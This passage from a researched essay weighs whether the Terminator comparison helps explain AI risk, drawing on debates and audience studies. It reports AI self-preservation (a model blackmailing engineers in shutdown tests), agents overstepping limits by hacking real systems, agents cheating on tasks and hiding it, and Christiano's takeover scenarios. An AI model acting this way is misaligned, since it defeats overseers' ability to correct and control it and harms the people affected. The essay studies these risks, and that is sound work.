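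Bengio summed up the disagreement as one about odds. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing misaligned goals, while Russell wouldn't accept even the remaining existential risk. Bengio found it hard to rule out AI that could foil attempts to control it, but he thought the question was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. According to *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun*, a later assessment of the thread, nobody seems to have changed their mind much.

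In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, Maarten Boudry offers a newer version of the argument from evolution, comparing AI development to the domestication of animals. People decide which systems get to "reproduce", and they select for friendliness and obedience. This describes how companies train AI better than natural selection does. But Christiano had described the same process, and he worried that selecting for systems that seem friendly could also produce ones that are good at appearing friendly. An AI system might work out what its developers are selecting for, whereas a dog can't work out what its breeder is looking for.

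### What has happened since

Bengio later changed his mind. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October 2026, he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning". He used to tell himself that catastrophic risks, if they were real, were remote, and that somebody else would fix them in time. When ChatGPT came out, he realized the field was much further along than he had assumed. In the letter, he also asked researchers at the leading AI companies to leave if they truly prioritized safety.

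Bengio was wrong when he told the BBC that very capable AI was a long way off, although his reversal doesn't directly address the films and an expert's change of mind isn't proof. Grefenstette's point about narrow skills in controlled settings is also out of date. Within seven years of the article, Bengio was telling the UN Security Council about AI agents that had launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

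He has also moved toward Russell's side of the argument about survival. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, wants to build AI around a model that has no agenda and only makes honest predictions. That makes sense if the danger comes from goals, because a system without goals would have no reason to resist being switched off.

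There is some evidence on whether current systems resist being shut down. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail engineers in some test scenarios to prevent its own shutdown. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said of chatbots that "they want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) is skeptical of the test behind that remark. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, because nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email saying that the company was shutting it down because of this goal. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to another server.

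That is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot had a survival instinct. It is less reassuring about the danger, because the setup is close to Russell's coffee robot. The model had one overriding goal and acted against a threat to that goal. When the magazine asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct, he answered in terms of subgoals. This is Russell's argument, and Zador and LeCun were attacking a different one.

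Christiano, who has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, is more worried than he was in 2019. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, quoted in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, he said that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems are in control and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the risk for the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview that month with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. That figure is higher because it includes cases in which AI could overthrow the government but doesn't.

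The takeover Christiano has in mind still doesn't look much like the films. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his view that an AI could recruit human allies and play people off against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its power. Skynet has no human allies, and by 2029 everyone knows who the enemy is. The first film comes closest to Christiano's view when Reese says of the nuclear war that "nobody even knew who started it".

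In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. It concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thought Anthropic was partly lucky to have avoided a worse incident, like the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had tried to avoid detection.

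If this conduct resembles either film, it resembles the first, and only with Yglesias's addition. A system that carries out a task without regard for limits is much like a Skynet that applies an order to eliminate threats too broadly. It is less like the Skynet that Reese describes, since nothing in Anthropic's conclusion suggests that the models saw people as a threat. The agents that hid their cheating have no counterpart in either film and are closer to Yudkowsky's con man. The shutdown tests look more like *Terminator 2*, but in the one Quanta Magazine describes, the researchers scripted both the goal and the threat.

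## Whether the comparison helps or hurts with an audience

Someone could think Skynet is a fair picture of the danger and still avoid mentioning it because the listener might laugh. skluug suspected that this was the real reason most people rejected the Terminator comparison. On this account, they know others find the films' plot silly, and they say AI risk is nothing like the films so that it won't seem silly too.

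### The fear of sounding silly

skluug thought this "fundamentally dishonest", since in a good-faith discussion a speaker should care first about whether a statement is true. It also seemed shortsighted. People find the plot silly largely because it involves an AI exterminating humanity, and a speaker who is worried about exactly that can't leave it out. A listener who is confused by the denial may even suspect the speaker of hiding something.

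A commenter called Mauricio replied that much communication happens before any good-faith discussion begins. Busy people have to decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and if it looks silly they will never get to the arguments. Mauricio was thinking of machine learning engineers and people who work on technology policy, many of whom were already skeptical. Since the films resemble the real concern in some ways and not in others, a speaker can honestly stress the differences. Mauricio added that listeners might suspect the speaker of getting the whole idea from a movie.

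skluug withdrew the charge of dishonesty, calling it "too idealistic" and agreeing that whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective. The practical argument survived. skluug answered that denying the likeness loses people too, since some hear "no", get bored and stop listening. Mauricio accepted this but thought engineers and policy staff mostly roll their eyes at the comparison, because their jobs select for people with practical interests.

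They disagreed partly about whom to persuade, and skluug thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it takes public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or the Apollo program, voters as well as engineers have to care, and voters need an explanation they can follow. skluug also suspected that many experts avoid the subject because working on it would seem strange to their friends and family, which is a reason to explain it to the friends and family too. But skluug conceded that public interest in climate change came after the experts had agreed, so persuading the experts may have to come first.

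Policy people may not mind silliness as much as Mauricio feared. The political scientist Charli Carpenter suggested in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, a blog post on science fiction and foreign policy, that they sometimes find it useful, because a silly metaphor can calm a heated argument and remind people who disagree about serious matters that they are all nerds. This was only a guess, though, and it concerns people already talking to each other, while Mauricio was worried about people who haven't yet agreed to listen.

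Piper's alternative to the films was Philip Morris, the tobacco company. A company can do enormous harm in pursuit of profit without hating its customers, so the comparison at least avoids the hateful robots she had complained about. But skluug asked what an AI like Philip Morris would look like, and whether it would be a big deal. The objection is fair, because cigarettes kill a great many people but nobody expects them to cause human extinction. A listener might reasonably conclude that ordinary regulation, such as warning labels, would be enough for AI.

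Aryeh Englander, another commenter, had tried the Terminator comparison on people and found that it worked. Most of them easily separated the time travel and humanoid robots from the main concern, especially if he pointed out the differences immediately. The comparison made the risk feel "viscerally real and scary", when it otherwise tended to come across as a curious thought experiment. The researcher in Yglesias's small-talk script takes the same approach. Englander's experience is encouraging, but he was recalling his own conversations, and people who privately thought he sounded ridiculous may have been too polite to say so.

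### Showing people Skynet

Another commenter thought people worried about AI should test their public relations strategies with focus groups. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment of telling one group that AI risk is like Terminator and another that it isn't, but several researchers have tested parts of the question.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing how the comparison affects an audience. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. They randomly assigned people to also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both or neither. People also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly-looking robots or movie villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the evil AI from an Avengers film), or no pictures. Everyone then answered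 questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for support from 0 to 4.

The pictures made no significant difference by themselves and mattered only in combination with the text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains next to the warning about the end of humanity. The average for everyone who read that warning by itself, whatever picture they saw, was 2.41. If Skynet had made the warning seem ridiculous, the villains should have raised support for AI, but they seem to have lowered it slightly. This mildly supports Yglesias's case. But the survey didn't ask whether people thought an AI takeover could happen, and a logo is a poor substitute for someone explaining why Skynet attacked.

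Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare people. The political scientists Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the label in a survey experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, published in 2018, which they summarized for Good Authority. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them. Before giving their opinions, half the sample answered questions about which science fiction films and shows they had seen, and this reminder had no significant effect overall either.

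The exception was the most devoted science fiction fans. They opposed autonomous weapons more than other people did, and more strongly still if the questions about films came first. The comparison may work best on fans like Yglesias. Still, armies were already developing the weapons in the survey, and people don't need a film to believe in those. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a film would help people believe in something stranger.

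Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, is "continually struck" by how much the Terminator films influence the debate on autonomous weapons, according to a passage from his book quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank. He wonders whether people would fear such machines if James Cameron had never made the films. But Young and Carpenter's respondents mostly gave moral and tactical reasons for their fears, and only a few mentioned science fiction. The films may therefore influence what people in the debate talk about without being the reason the public is afraid.

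Reminding people of Skynet has little effect, perhaps because they are already thinking of it. In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis, Obozintsev (2018) gave 176 American students one of four versions of a newspaper article about software that reads emotions. The version with only warnings did not make them more worried. Whichever version they read, most of them mentioned a threat to humanity when she asked what AI brought to mind, with answers including "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". She suggests that the warnings had no effect because the students had already thought about the dangers. The warnings were also about insurers and employers monitoring people's moods, which is probably less frightening than a nuclear strike.

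The films have reached a lot of people. A 2016 CBS News survey, cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), found that only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Even people who haven't watched them know roughly what happens. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology. Half the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, the month Yglesias's essay appeared, and the rest about three years later. Many students thought first of *Terminator* when asked to imagine a very bad future with AI. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

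The students mostly used the films as illustrations, or as shorthand the interviewer would understand, and rarely as forecasts. Of the 60, six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, two called it highly realistic, and the rest thought it was exaggerated but had some truth in it. This supports skluug's view that people can take the idea of a dangerous AI from a film without believing in the time travel.

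The students in Vicsek and Pinter's interviews tended to place AI disasters 100 to 200 years away. A listener may therefore agree that Skynet could happen and still feel no need to do anything about it. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble a film plot, which is Mauricio's worry. They didn't test this, since nobody in the interviews was trying to persuade the students of anything. Students who had used ChatGPT by the second round of interviews relied less on science fiction and more on their own experience, so Skynet may matter less to an audience now than it did when Yglesias recommended the comparison.

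### Telling people about extinction

The Terminator comparison is one way to tell people that AI might wipe them out, and some critics dislike that message in any form. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence distract people from more pressing problems. One said that such stories are easy to tell, but that this doesn't mean they describe the greatest risk.

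Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result, but the drop disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with 4,800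 people.

The headlines imitated the New York Times and didn't involve films, so they can't show whether people would take the same warning less seriously if it mentioned Skynet. They do suggest that Yglesias needn't worry much about drawing attention away from biased algorithms, at least in a single conversation.

A longer warning can also change minds. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 97 people read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, and the readers' views shifted substantially in one sitting. Another 718 people read neutral articles, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms, as something that thinks and makes decisions. Talking about Skynet as a character with a mind of its own may therefore do less harm than critics of such language fear, though one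 reading session can't rule out a slow effect from decades of films.

People who believe a warning may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages to find out which would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Jobs and children did best overall and existential risk did worst, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

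Trippenbach and his colleagues campaign for the public to demand regulation of AI, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make that theme fail. But their method only ranks messages against each other, and a message can come last and still persuade people. Each theme had only three messages, so its average also depends heavily on how each one was written. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. The campaigners write that films like *Terminator* give audiences a familiar reference point but may leave them thinking that an AI takeover belongs with "superhero villains". This is their opinion, since they didn't test a message about Skynet.

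The polls they cite, which run to 2025, show that about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a similar pattern. In an earlier poll, 59% of Americans had agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% had disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of the dissenters, was that other things mattered more. The main obstacle with the general public may therefore be people's other worries, more than AI risk sounding silly.

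The Terminator comparison might help because it is vivid. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* found that stories about one identifiable victim left people somewhat more concerned than stories about statistical victims, apparently because they were more vivid. The paper recommends analogies that people can easily imagine, and Skynet fits that description. But the study compared kinds of victim, so its advice about analogies goes beyond what it tested.

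In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner says he thinks people turn to Terminator because there is too little real history of the world ending to draw on, and he is surprised only that they don't do it more often. By the summer of 2026 there was a little real history, and the message-testing firm Engagious tested it on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women.

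According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. They no longer regarded talk of future catastrophe as fearmongering.

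The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, which is very close to skluug's advice to acknowledge with good humor that the idea sounds crazy and then stick to it. Participants responded by naming films, including *Terminator*, *2001* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film about murderous trucks, but they still took the danger more seriously. However, Engagious changed two things at once, credits the Hugging Face story for the result, and doesn't report how many people took part. The safest reading is that a reminder of Hollywood needn't ruin a warning if the speaker also has a real incident to describe, which Yglesias didn't have in 2022.

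### New films

Yglesias also wanted new films. In his Slow Boring essay, he suggested investing in more popular stories about AI risk, which needn't be "didactic", such as an adaptation of *The Caves of Steel*, Isaac Asimov's novel about a detective with a robot partner. The first of Asimov's three laws forbids robots to harm a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing.

Yglesias quotes the standard objection to treating Asimov's laws of robotics as a solution to alignment. A robot that strictly obeyed the law against letting humans come to harm would interfere constantly to prevent the smallest risk of the slightest injury. A robot that could obey it loosely would need human judgment about when to apply the law, and nobody has explained how to put that into a machine. Yglesias calls this "a great point" and thinks it is a reason to make a film about the laws. A hit would prompt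 articles explaining what is wrong with them, and researchers could say they were looking for a version that works.

This argument is cleverer than defending the accuracy of *Terminator*, because the film can be wrong as long as the mistake is interesting. But Yglesias doesn't mention *I, Robot*, a 2004 hit with Will Smith that brought the Three Laws to a large audience without making alignment a widely discussed subject. Perhaps it came too early, when very few people were working on the problem and could have written articles about it.

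For a more successful precedent, skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on how the United States came to take asteroids seriously. A comet struck Jupiter and made the news, and then *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". Around the same time, the people who wanted to prepare for asteroids got political support that stayed bipartisan, and they have since done much of what they set out to do. skluug admits that Ord was not optimistic about repeating this with other risks.

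In Ord's account, the comet came before the films. Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar point about *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war. They think it moved public opinion because people knew about Hiroshima and many still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. In both cases the audience already knew that such a thing could happen, and film made them think about it. *The Terminator* came out a year after *The Day After*, but its audience had never seen a computer turn against anyone. A film released after the Hugging Face incident would have a better chance of moving public opinion.

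A new film about AI might not need to depict another disaster. The students in Budapest could easily describe a machine uprising, but when Vicsek and Pinter asked them for a good future with AI, many could suggest little beyond better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. A few said they wanted films that showed a future worth aiming for. A story in which a man and a robot solve a murder together would at least offer an alternative to Skynet.
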